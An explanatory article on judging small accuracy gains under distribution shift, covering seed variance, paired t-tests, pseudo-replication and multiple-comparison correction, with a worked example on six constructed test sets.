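# Testing small accuracy gains under distribution shift: paired t-tests across random seeds and false-discovery-rate correction

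## Small gains on shifted data and the statistical terms they need

Machine-learning researchers often compare two methods whose accuracies differ by less than a percentage point and must decide whether the difference is real. Suppose a new method classifies 62.4% of test examples correctly and the baseline it is compared with classifies 61.7%, each averaged over five training runs. The test data also differ in kind from the training data, as they tend to once a model is deployed. On a test set of 10,000 images, the gap is 70 images. A better method could produce that gap, but so could chance variation across five runs of an equally good method.

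The usual way to tell improvement from luck is a significance test across repeated runs, with a correction when researchers test several data sets or methods. Many papers omit this test. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) describes the typical paper, in which researchers train the baseline and the new variant once each, find a gain of one or two points, and call it significant.

### Shifted data

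A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of its test data. A distribution describes which kinds of example occur in the population behind a data set, and how often. A shifted test set is a labelled test set from a different distribution than the training data, while an in-distribution test set comes from the same distribution.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten data sets with shifts that arise in practice. In one of them, Camelyon17, a model must find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that was not in its training data and whose equipment and routines may differ. Standard training reached 93.2% accuracy on new slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from the unseen hospital.

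Researchers also create shifts on purpose. CIFAR-10-C contains the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, damaged in 15 ways (such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression) at five levels of severity. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran a standard classifier on all 75 combinations. Its accuracy, averaged over the 15 kinds of damage, was 86.9% at the mildest level and 56.5% at the most severe.

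Other test sets replace photographs with drawings. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes it as a test of robustness to the removal of texture. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of CLIP, an image-and-text model, at 66.7% on ImageNet and 46.1% on the sketches. Whether sketches are a shift depends on the training data, though. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) traced much of CLIP's apparent strength on drawings to drawings in its training set.

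### Why the gains are often small

Specialised methods have mostly recovered little of the accuracy lost in large drops like these. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight such methods with standard training on seven image data sets. They gave every method the same network, data augmentation and search for good settings, and trained 45,900 networks in all. No method beat the average accuracy of standard training by more than one percentage point.

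Their baseline matters as much as that result. On Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in several styles, their standard training scored 67.5%, against 65.5% for the best specialised method in the earlier literature. They suspect the difference comes from their larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. Two points is more than most of the gains discussed here, so a method can look good because its authors compared it with a poorly tuned baseline, and a test across seeds won't detect the problem.

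Another, more general reason for the small gains is probably that accuracy on shifted data correlates strongly with accuracy on in-distribution data. Earlier work found this pattern, and *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) starts from it. If it holds, whatever makes a model better in general also makes it better on shifted data, and a strong baseline already has most of the available gain.

Gains on shifted data are often small, but not always. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) found both small and large gains in one benchmark of models that combine inputs such as video and sound. For judging sentiment, the best specialised method scored 66.60%, against 65.63% for standard training. For diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, it scored 78.23% against 69.90%, a gap large enough to detect without a sensitive test.

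Test-time adaptation shows the same mixture. Its methods update a trained model on the test data as they arrive, without using the correct labels. On CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha measured average gains of 12 to 13 points over the unadapted model. But each of their three adaptation methods also lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mainly under mild damage where the unadapted model was already at 90% or above. Two of the three methods differed by 0.09 points on average. Changes in accuracy are closer to zero on new photographs, where the shift is gentler. Huang and colleagues applied 23 adaptation methods to CLIP on ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of test photographs for ImageNet. Nine of the 23 scored within a point of the unadapted model, and four of those nine were below it.

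### Seeds, p-values and the two kinds of error

A neural network starts with random weights and trains on data in random order. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and changing it gives a model with somewhat different accuracy. Du added label smoothing, a common training technique, to an image classifier that learned from noisy labels. The gain was 1.88 points in a single run but averaged 1.02 points over three seeds, with a 95% interval from −1.26 to 2.25.

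The spread in accuracy between repeated runs varies widely by task. In the data sets of Koh and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs on shifted data was 0.1 points for code completion and 6.4 points for the tumour slides. A gain of 0.7 points would be easy to see in code completion but hard to distinguish from run-to-run variation on the tumour slides, unless the two methods' accuracies rose and fell together from seed to seed.

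A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. Here the null hypothesis is that the new method's accuracy, averaged over all the seeds the researchers might have drawn, is no higher than the baseline's. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true.

A crude test that illustrates the definition is to run both methods on the same five seeds and count only which one wins each time. If the new method made no difference, each seed would be a fair coin toss, and the new method would win all five with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or 3.1%. No result is more extreme, so 3.1% is the p-value. With four wins, the p-value also includes the chance of five, so it rises to 6/32, or 19%.

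A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 3.1% does not mean there is a 3.1% chance that the method does nothing, though people often read it that way. A large p-value does not prove equality either. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes it as only an absence of evidence against the null hypothesis.

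Before running the test, researchers choose a significance level, conventionally 0.05. If the p-value is below it, they reject the null hypothesis and call the gain significant. A false positive is a significant result when there is no real gain. The significance level limits how often this happens in a single test whose assumptions hold. A false negative is a real gain that the test fails to detect, and power is the probability that the test detects a real gain of a given size.

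Tests don't automatically limit false negatives, which are common with few seeds. A method that helps and would beat the baseline on 80% of all seeds wins five out of five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The coin-toss test therefore has a power of about 33% and misses this improvement about two times in three. The t-test, which researchers use far more often, also accounts for the sizes of the differences.

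The calculation above is a one-sided test because only wins counted as evidence against the null hypothesis of no gain. In a two-sided test, the null hypothesis is that the methods are equal, so losses count as evidence too. Five losses in a row would then be as extreme as five wins, which doubles the p-value from 1/32 (3.1%) to 2/32 (6.3%), and the five wins are no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

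The choice between one-sided and two-sided tests is therefore disputed. A one-sided test fits when researchers only want to know whether to adopt the new method, since they would reject a harmful method and a useless one alike. It also detects real gains more often. Krishnamachari nevertheless recommends two-sided tests by default, and allows one-sided tests only when researchers had a strong reason to expect a direction and committed to it before seeing the data. Someone who instead picks the side that came out ahead after seeing the results has a false-positive rate of 10% while reporting 5%. A one-sided test for gains also can't distinguish harm from no effect, and test-time adaptation sometimes does harm.

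### Several comparisons at once

The 5% cap applies to one test. Researchers who work on distribution shift seldom run just one, because a method that claims robustness has to face several kinds of shift. Suppose they test a worthless method on six shifted test sets, each at the 0.05 level, and suppose the six tests are independent. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, and all six avoid one with probability 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

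1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or 26%. With one test for each of the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, the same formula gives 98%. Test sets that share the same training runs are not independent, so the true figure for them differs, but the expected number of false positives among six tests of a worthless method stays at 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 either way.

If a paper evaluates a method on six test sets and highlights the only significant gain, a reader who sees only that result can't distinguish the paper from one that ran a single test and found a significant gain. The remedy is to require smaller p-values as the number of tests grows, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a widely used rule for doing so.

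Papers differ in how many repetitions they run and whether they correct for multiple tests. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026), which combines several models to cope with changes in the mix of classes, tests its method against every baseline at every degree of shift on two text data sets. It uses two-sided t-tests over 20 random splits of the data and states that it applies no correction, which lets false positives accumulate over many tests. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of image classifiers, pairs its runs by seed and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to every set of comparisons. However, it has only three seeds, which by its own account give little power, so it will miss most small gains.

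In a constructed example, researchers train a classifier five times, each with a different seed. They want to know on which of six shifted test sets, A to F, test-time adaptation improves accuracy. They measure each trained model's accuracy on every test set with and without adaptation. The adapted model is the new method and the unadapted model is the baseline, so each test set yields five pairs of accuracies.

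Researchers first decide which parts of the training to repeat, and run both methods under the same seeds. For each seed, they subtract the baseline's accuracy from the method's to get the paired difference in percentage points. They then run a one-sided t-test on the five differences for each test set to get a p-value. They also check, ideally before training anything, whether five seeds give the test enough power. Finally, they apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the six p-values and word their claim to fit the seeds and test sets they used.

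## What repeated training runs measure and what they leave out

Suppose the average gain from test-time adaptation on test set A is significant in the constructed example. The t-test compares that gain with the variation between the five training runs. Only the training runs varied, because all five models classified the same images. The result is therefore evidence that the gain would appear again if the researchers trained models with new seeds and evaluated them on those same images.

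A t-test across seeds only provides evidence about whether a gain generalises to new training runs. Most readers also want to know whether it generalises to new examples from the same shifted distribution, and perhaps to new kinds of shift. If test set A contains foggy street scenes, for example, they want to know whether adaptation helps on new foggy scenes, and perhaps in snow or with a different camera.

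Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, give a notation that makes the difference precise. They treat data as a mixture of domains, such as schools, regions or types of hospital admission. If P_d is the distribution of examples in domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the test data, then the test distribution is

P_test = Σ q_d P_d,

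and the training distribution is the same sum with different shares. A new training run changes the model and leaves the test examples alone. New examples are fresh draws from the same P_test. A new shift changes the shares q_d, or gives weight to a domain that had none before.

### How much trained models really differ

Two runs of the same training recipe might score 94.3% and 94.6% on a test set. One model may be better, meaning it would be right more often on an unlimited supply of images from the same distribution. Or the two may be equally good overall but score differently on the borderline images in this test set.

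In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs (passes through the training data), running each setting 60,000 times with different seeds. After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points between runs. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points, which is more than many published gains.

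Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. After 64 epochs, the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the single best run was no better than average there. Picking the best-scoring of many seeds would therefore have raised the reported accuracy without producing a better model.

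The explanation is that the fully trained networks made nearly independent errors. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 21.97% of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. When all errors are independent, a run's accuracy on the test set is the average of many separate biased coin tosses, and its variance follows from the biases. Let ε_i be the share of runs that misclassify image i, and let n be the number of images. The variance of the error rate is then

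(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i).

For the 64-epoch runs this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the observed 0.149.

The small excess over the prediction shows how much the models truly differ. Jordan proved that an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on the whole distribution, is

σ̂² = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance across runs − (1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)].

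With the rounded figures above, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points. Jordan reports 0.033. True differences between fully trained models account for only about a twentieth of the variance in test-set accuracy. Among models trained for 4 epochs, true differences account for most of the variance. The observed standard deviation for those models was 0.56 points, while independent errors would explain only 0.22, and the estimate for true accuracy was 0.52.

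These results don't carry over to shifted data. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 71.0%, and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on five test sets.

| Test set | Contents | Standard deviation of true accuracy between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Photographs from the training distribution | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
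| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 0.257 |

The variance in accuracy on sketches is 13 times that on ImageNet-V2 and nearly 60 times that on the validation set. The 1,000 networks perform almost equally well on ordinary photographs but differ noticeably in how well they recognise drawings. Jordan calculates that a typical group of 50 runs contains two networks whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than one percentage point.

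Jordan wrote that the cause was unknown, but pointed to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024). They showed that, in a simple logistic regression model without pretraining, behaviour on inputs unlike any in the training data depends more heavily on the initial weights. The training data don't determine how the model should treat such inputs, so training leaves part of the random initialization unchanged.

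On an in-distribution test set, most of the spread between fully trained runs comes from the limited number of test images, and a larger test set would shrink it. On shifted data such as sketches, a larger share of the spread comes from real differences between models, which only more training runs, not more sketches, can average out. A single run is also a poorer guide to a method on sketches. If a researcher trains one model with each of two equally good methods, the difference between their true accuracies on sketches has a standard deviation of 0.257 × √2, or about 0.36 points, before any test-set noise. A gain of 0.3 points between two such models would be unremarkable.

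Researchers also cannot measure the spread once and reuse it for other shifts. In Jordan's experiment, a network that did unusually well on sketches was no more likely than others to do well on ObjectNet, and accuracy on one explained about 0.1% of the variance in the other. The strongest link was between sketches and ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images, and there the figure was 14%.

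Jordan also found large true differences between runs without a distribution shift, when training was unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of true accuracy between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found a far larger spread in a different kind of robustness. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. For 100 test digits, they tried to prove that no change to the image below a certain size could alter the network's answer. A network's certified robustness is the share of digits for which the proof succeeds. At one size of change, it averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation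 of 28.9 points across the ten seeds. The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped each training run once it reached 99.4% accuracy.

Chance in the choice of 100 digits can't explain the 28.9 points, since independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 5. Seeds that did well on one half of the digits also did well on the other, with correlations of 97% to 99%. The differences between models were therefore real, the opposite of Jordan's result for accuracy on CIFAR-10. The evidence was less clear on a second data set, images of the surface of Mars that may or may not show frost. The standard deviation reached 11.8 points at one size of change, but at the five others it was between 4.9 and 6.3, not much above what independent errors on 100 images could produce. The correlations between halves ranged from 31% to 83%, and these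 are rough estimates because there were only ten seeds.

Le and Cao also listed 11 papers on certified robustness whose largest reported gains lie between 2.04 and 9.85 points, none of them with a confidence interval. Comparing these gains with the standard deviation of a single run doesn't refute them, because an average over many runs has a smaller error, but it does mean that a gain between two single runs is weak evidence. Certified robustness concerns tiny worst-case changes to an image rather than a new distribution, so the figures don't transfer to test sets like A to F. The warning that models with almost the same ordinary accuracy can differ widely on another measure still applies.

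### What a new seed changes and what it leaves fixed

A new seed changes the initial weights and the data order, and usually any random augmentation, such as flipping or cropping images. The training examples and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training) stay the same. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each of these sources contributes to the variation in results on five tasks: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained 200 times, randomising that source and holding the others fixed.

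Bouthillier and colleagues found that the sample of data caused the most variance in results. They varied it by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new training set at random, with replacement, from the available examples and testing on the examples left out. Initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and data order produced about as much as initial weights. For hyperparameters, they ran 20 independent searches with each of three common search methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search. Hyperparameter choice contributed on average about as much variance as initial weights.

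Much of the variance from data sampling probably came from sampling the test set. On the three classification tasks checked, the data-sampling variance roughly matched what a binomial formula predicts from the number of test examples alone. This agrees with Jordan's finding that in-distribution scores fluctuate mainly because test sets are finite.

Bouthillier and colleagues note that the contributions of the separate sources of randomness do not add up to the total, and Jordan's experiments suggest why. In 64-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 when everything random varied. Even smaller changes had a similar effect. After 128 epochs, two networks that differed at the start only in a single weight, multiplied by 1.001, disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different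 seeds. Long training amplifies any small difference into nearly the full spread, so it hardly matters which random factor a seed controls. It does matter in short runs. After 4 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave about a quarter less variance than varying everything.

Whatever a researcher holds fixed across runs puts a limit on what more runs can achieve. If all runs share the same hyperparameters and the same data, their results are correlated, because a choice that happens to favour the method favours it in every run. Bouthillier and colleagues express this with the variance of an average over k runs:

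V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV,

where V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the average correlation between runs. The first part vanishes as k grows, but the second approaches ρV and stays there. Rearranged, the formula says that k correlated runs are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand runs are worth no more than two.

In one study, researchers trained models up to 100 times, changing only the initial weights, which was the most common practice at the time. Even on the task where this worked best, the average was only as reliable as that of two complete repetitions with new data and a new hyperparameter search. When they randomised everything except the hyperparameter search, the average of 100 runs was as reliable as that of between 2 and 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task. This took 21 hours of computing, against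 1,070 hours for 100 complete repetitions. So researchers who can do only a few runs get a more reliable average by also redrawing the training data, for instance, than by changing only the seed.

### New examples from the same distribution

Researchers seldom compare the uncertainty from seeds with the uncertainty from test examples in the same experiment. Chen (2026) did so for software that recognises animal behaviour, in *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline*. The experiment compared hBehaveMAE, a neural network that learns from unlabelled recordings how to represent movement, with a statistical summary of the animals' positions and speeds. A simple classifier used each representation to detect attacks, investigation and mounting in videos of two mice. The score, from 0 to 100, averages over the three behaviours and penalises both missed and false detections.

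The summary scored 79.7. Chen trained hBehaveMAE three times with different seeds, and the resulting models scored 75.9, 75.2 and 73.8, so the summary led by 4.8 points on average. To estimate the uncertainty in this lead, Chen recalculated it 10,000 times, resampling seeds, test videos or both with replacement, and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. The table gives the three intervals.

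| What Chen resampled | 95% interval for the lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | +3.8 to +5.9 |
| 19 test videos only | +3.0 to +8.4 |
| Seeds and test videos together | +2.7 to +8.5 |

The seed interval is less than half as wide as the interval for seeds and videos together. It is also cruder than it looks, because its ends are the lead over the best seed and the lead over the worst. A random draw of three seeds picks the best one all three times in 1 case out of 27, or 3.7% of the time. That is more than the 2.5% a 95% range leaves out at each end, so the range reaches that extreme and can't go beyond it.

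The interval widths combine as expected for independent errors. The seed interval is 2.1 points wide and the video interval 5.4, and √(2.1² + 5.4²) is 5.8, the width of the joint interval. By this measure the seeds contribute only about 13% of the total variance, so adding seeds would barely have narrowed the joint interval, while adding videos would have narrowed it a good deal. One reason the videos matter so much is that only 5 of the 19 contain attacks.

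The conclusion holds here because all three intervals lie above zero, but it might not have held for a smaller lead. With the same uncertainty, a lead of 2 points would have had an interval from +1.0 to +3.1 based on seeds alone, which a paper reporting only the seeds would have presented as a clear win. With the videos included, the interval would have run from −0.1 to +5.7, which includes zero.

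Some intervals leave out the variation between training runs instead. Chen trained most of the other networks once or used versions released by their developers, and computed the intervals for those comparisons by resampling only the test data. These intervals describe how one particular trained model would compare on new examples.

Chen's test videos came from the same source as the training videos, so this is not a case of distribution shift. On shifted data, seeds could well account for a larger share of the variation relative to test examples, since Jordan's networks varied much more on sketches than on photographs. The relative size of the two sources depends on the method and the number of independent test examples, so researchers have to measure both.

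### New kinds of shift

A gain can also hold across new seeds and new examples but reverse on another data set. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) adapted hate-speech classifiers from one collection of posts to another and averaged every result over three seeds. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a hateful post above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method combined labels from a large language model with 2,000 human labels. On HatEval, a collection of tweets, it reached 0.871 and 0.865, depending on the classifier's initial training data, compared with 0.799 for the language model alone.

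Those test posts came from a random split of HatEval's original training data. On HatEval's official test set, the order reversed. The same method scored 0.657 and 0.683, and the language model scored 0.763. The change is too large to come from the random choice of a couple of thousand posts. Shubeli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tweets with certain hashtags or terms were labelled hateful at different rates in the official training and test sets. The two HatEval test sets therefore come from different distributions, and running more seeds on the first split would not have revealed the problem.

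Chen's comparisons contain a similar reversal. HiDRA, a network built for pairs of mice, beat the plain summary by 3.5 points on videos of two mice and lost to it by 7.3 points on recordings of three. Both differences are much larger than chance variation in the test examples would explain. The two data sets pose different tasks, so this is a harsher change than most distribution shifts, but test-time adaptation also helps in some CIFAR-10-C conditions and harms in others.

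The accuracy an ordinary model loses under a shift also varies widely. Gardner and colleagues assembled 15 prediction tasks with real shifts and trained well-tuned standard models on each. The loss ranged from 1.25 points, for predicting income in a different region, to 34.49 points, for predicting whether pupils at a different school would answer the next question correctly. Although they chose tasks from many fields, they limited their conclusions to shifts like the ones they tested.

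### Adding up the three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose researchers average a method's gain over r seeds, N test examples and k shifted test sets. If the seeds, examples and shifts are each a random sample from a larger population, the variance of that average gain is

Var(average gain) = s²/r + σ²_example/N + σ²_shift/k.

A t-test across seeds uses only the seed term, s²/r, where s is the standard deviation between seeds of the average gain on the fixed test sets. It includes both the true differences between trained models and the coin-toss noise that Jordan's formula subtracts, because that noise also changes from run to run. In the example term, σ_example measures how much the gain, averaged over seeds, varies between test examples within a shift. In the shift term, σ_shift measures how much it varies between kinds of shift.

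The terms to include in the sum depend on the claim. A claim about new training runs on the same test sets needs only the seed term. A claim about new examples also needs the example term, and a claim about new shifts needs the seed, example and shift terms.

As a hypothetical example of how much this can matter, suppose a method gains 0.7 points on average over six shifted test sets of 10,000 different images each, with five seeds and an s of 0.3 points.

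- The seed term is 0.3²/5 = 0.018, which gives a standard error of 0.13 points. The gain is more than five times as large.
- Suppose the method and the baseline consistently disagree on 10% of the images, so that the method gains 100 points on some of these and loses 100 on others. The variance per image is then about 0.1 × 100² = 1,000, and the example term is 1,000/60,000 = 0.017. The standard error rises to 0.19 points.
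- Suppose the true gain has a standard deviation of 1 point between kinds of shift. The shift term is 1/6 = 0.167, and the standard error rises to 0.45 points. The gain is now only about one and a half times as large.

Training 50 models instead of 5 would take far more compute but lower that last standard error only from 0.45 to 0.43, which would barely strengthen the claim about new shifts.

The shift term is the least reliable of the three. Researchers can draw seeds at random and can often treat test examples as a random sample, but for shifts they use whatever test sets exist, and those may be easier, harder or more alike than the conditions in which a model will be used. With six test sets, the estimate of σ_shift is also rough. Researchers can still use the formula to see that a claim about new shifts rests on six observations, however many models they trained.

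### Repeated measurements that are not extra seeds

The formula works only if r, N and k count independent things. Treating repeated measurements of the same thing as independent is called pseudo-replication, and it makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

With test-time adaptation, repeated evaluations of one model are easy to mistake for repeated training runs. The model is updated on each test batch, so its accuracy can depend on the size and order of the batches. Evaluating one trained model on five orderings of the test data can therefore give five different accuracies. Their spread measures only the effect of order on that model. If the model happens to benefit from adaptation more than most, all five accuracies will include that advantage.

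The problem is less obvious when there are several models. Suppose researchers train five models and evaluate each with four batch sizes, giving 20 paired differences. If the differences from the same model have a correlation of 0.8, then by the formula for correlated runs, the four results from each model carry as much information as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent ones. All 20 together carry about as much information as six seeds. If researchers treat them as 20 seeds and test at the 0.05 level, a method with no effect will appear significant about 20% of the time in a one-sided t-test and about a third of the time in a two-sided test.

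Testing on more examples can't replace training with more seeds. With one trained model and 10,000 test images, a researcher can test whether adaptation changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and may get a tiny p-value. That test is valid for this one model on new images from the same distribution, but it doesn't support a claim about the method, because another training run might produce a model that gains less.

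Test examples and shifts are also easy to overcount. Neighbouring frames of a video look almost the same, so Chen resampled whole videos instead of single frames. The 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C all contain the same 10,000 pictures, so its N is much closer to 10,000 than to 750,000. The conditions are not 75 independent shifts either, because fog at severity level 3 is a lot like fog at level 4. In the tumour data set Camelyon17, the test slides come from one unseen hospital. More slides from that hospital would make the accuracy estimate more precise, but k would still be 1.

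The remedy for repeated evaluations is to average them within each trained model before running any significance test. In the constructed example, if the researchers adapt every model with four batch sizes, they average the four gains for each seed and test set. The t-test for each of the test sets A to F then uses five paired differences, one per trained model.

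## Pairing runs by seed and computing the one-sided t-test

After averaging repeated evaluations, the researchers in the constructed example have one accuracy per method, seed and test set. The table shows their results on test set A, in percent.

| Seed | Baseline (unadapted) | Method (adapted) | Paired difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0 | 61.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 63.2 | 63.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 60.1 | 61.2 | 1.1 |
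| 4 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 61.7 | 62.4 | 0.70 |

The baseline accuracies span 3.1 points, more than four times the average gain, and the ranges of the two methods overlap almost completely. But the adapted model was more accurate than the unadapted one under every seed. Seed 2 produced a good model and seed 3 a poor one, with or without adaptation. A paired test uses only the per-seed differences in the last column, where most of the variation between good and poor seeds cancels out.

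### Why subtraction removes noise

Let X be the method's accuracy and Y the baseline's accuracy under the same seed. The variance of X is the average squared distance of X from its mean. The covariance of X and Y is the average product of their distances from their means, and it is positive when seeds that are good for one method tend to be good for the other. If a and b are the two distances for one seed, then X − Y lies a − b from its own mean, and (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Averaging over seeds gives the variance identity:

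Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y).

If the two methods ran under unrelated seeds, the covariance would be zero and the two variances would simply add. On set A, Var(X) is 0.745, Var(Y) is 1.450 and Cov(X, Y) is 1.035. (For a sample of five, these averages divide by four, because the distances are from the sample's own mean.) The variance of the paired difference is therefore

0.745 + 1.450 − 2 × 1.035 = 0.125,

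which is 94% less than the 2.195 that unrelated seeds would give. The correlation, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, is 0.996. Few real comparisons will be that tidy.

Pairing by seed is useful outside significance testing too. *FlowCred* (2026), a method for training text-to-video systems, compares candidate prompts by their rewards under the same random seeds, because the differences are less noisy than under separate seeds.

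### The calculation on set A

The paired t-test has five steps.

1. Average the paired differences. The mean is 0.70 points.
2. Compute their standard deviation. The differences lie 0.2, −0.5, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 from the mean. The squares add up to 0.50, dividing by four gives 0.125, and the square root is 0.354.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of seeds to get the standard error, 0.354/√5 = 0.158. It estimates how much the average gain would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with five new seeds.
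4. Divide the mean by the standard error to get the t-statistic, 0.70/0.158 = 4.43.
5. Find the probability of a t-statistic of 4.43 or more when the true gain is zero. This is the one-sided p-value, 0.0057.

Step 5 uses the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind the standard deviation. There are four because the fifth difference follows from the mean and the other four. Five differences give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and when that estimate is too small, t is too large. The t distribution accounts for this by having heavier tails than the normal distribution. Treating 4.43 as a normal variable would give a p-value of about 5 in a million instead of about 1 in 175.

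The two-sided p-value is 0.0114, twice the one-sided value. For a 95% confidence interval, the researchers multiply the standard error by 2.776, the value that |t| exceeds 5% of the time with 4 degrees of freedom. The interval is 0.70 ± 0.44 points, or 0.26 to 1.14. The evidence for a gain is therefore good, but the size of the gain is uncertain by a factor of about four.

The test requires the differences to be independent across seeds and roughly normal. Five differences are too few to check normality, a problem the next section addresses. The test does not require the two methods to have equal variance, so it does not matter that the adapted models vary less than the unadapted ones (a standard deviation of 0.86 points against 1.20).

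The SciPy call `ttest_rel(method, baseline, alternative="greater")` does the whole calculation. Swapping the first two arguments gives a p-value of 0.994, which could be misread as evidence that the method failed.

### The same accuracies without the pairing

Suppose the researchers had trained ten models under ten different seeds, adapted five of them, and happened to get the same ten accuracies. The rows of the table would then mean nothing. The variance of the difference between the two averages would be the sum of their separate variances, and the standard error would be

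√(0.745/5 + 1.450/5) = √(0.149 + 0.290) = 0.663.

Now t is 0.70/0.663, or 1.06. The usual test for two independent groups with unequal variances is Welch's t-test, which adjusts the degrees of freedom. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), a study of models trained under privacy protection, prints the formula. With u = 0.149 and v = 0.290 for the two terms under the root, it gives

(u + v)² / (u²/4 + v²/4) = 7.25

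degrees of freedom. The one-sided p-value is about 0.16, so the accuracies that gave strong evidence for a gain when paired now give almost none. To bring the unpaired standard error down to 0.158, the researchers would need about 88 seeds per method, or 176 trained models instead of the five they actually trained.

If two methods' scores are independent, the standard deviation of their difference is the square root of the sum of their variances, √(σ_A² + σ_B²). Bouthillier et al. use this formula in their main text, but an appendix gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B. That would be correct only if the two methods' scores had a correlation of −1 across seeds. On set A, the mistaken formula gives a standard error of 0.92 instead of 0.66, which makes the unpaired comparison look less precise than it is and exaggerates the benefit of pairing.

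The benefit of pairing depends on the correlation between the paired runs. The next table varies only this correlation and keeps the gain of 0.70 points and the spread of both methods from set A.

| Correlation between paired runs | Standard error (points) | t | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.663 | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.481 | 1.46 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.326 | 2.15 | 0.049 |
| 0.9 | 0.255 | 2.75 | 0.026 |
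| 0.996 (set A) | 0.158 | 4.43 | 0.0057 |

With five seeds and this much spread, a gain of 0.7 points becomes significant only when the correlation between paired runs reaches about 0.8, so a moderate correlation is not enough.

### When a shared seed correlates two runs

For test-time adaptation, the two accuracies for each seed are plausibly highly correlated, because both evaluations start from the same trained model and share its strengths and weaknesses on foggy scenes. Jordan's networks differed most from run to run on shifted data such as sketches, and pairing can remove that kind of variation, though not necessarily all of it. In set A, the paired differences still vary because the weakest model gained most from adaptation and the strongest gained least.

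Pairing by seed may not reduce the variance when two methods train separately, even if they start from identical weights and see the data in the same order. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) calls this setup "a genuine paired design", but its method skips some examples to save about half of the backward passes in training, so its weights soon differ from the baseline's. Pairing reduces the variance of the accuracy difference only if the two methods' final accuracies are still positively correlated across seeds.

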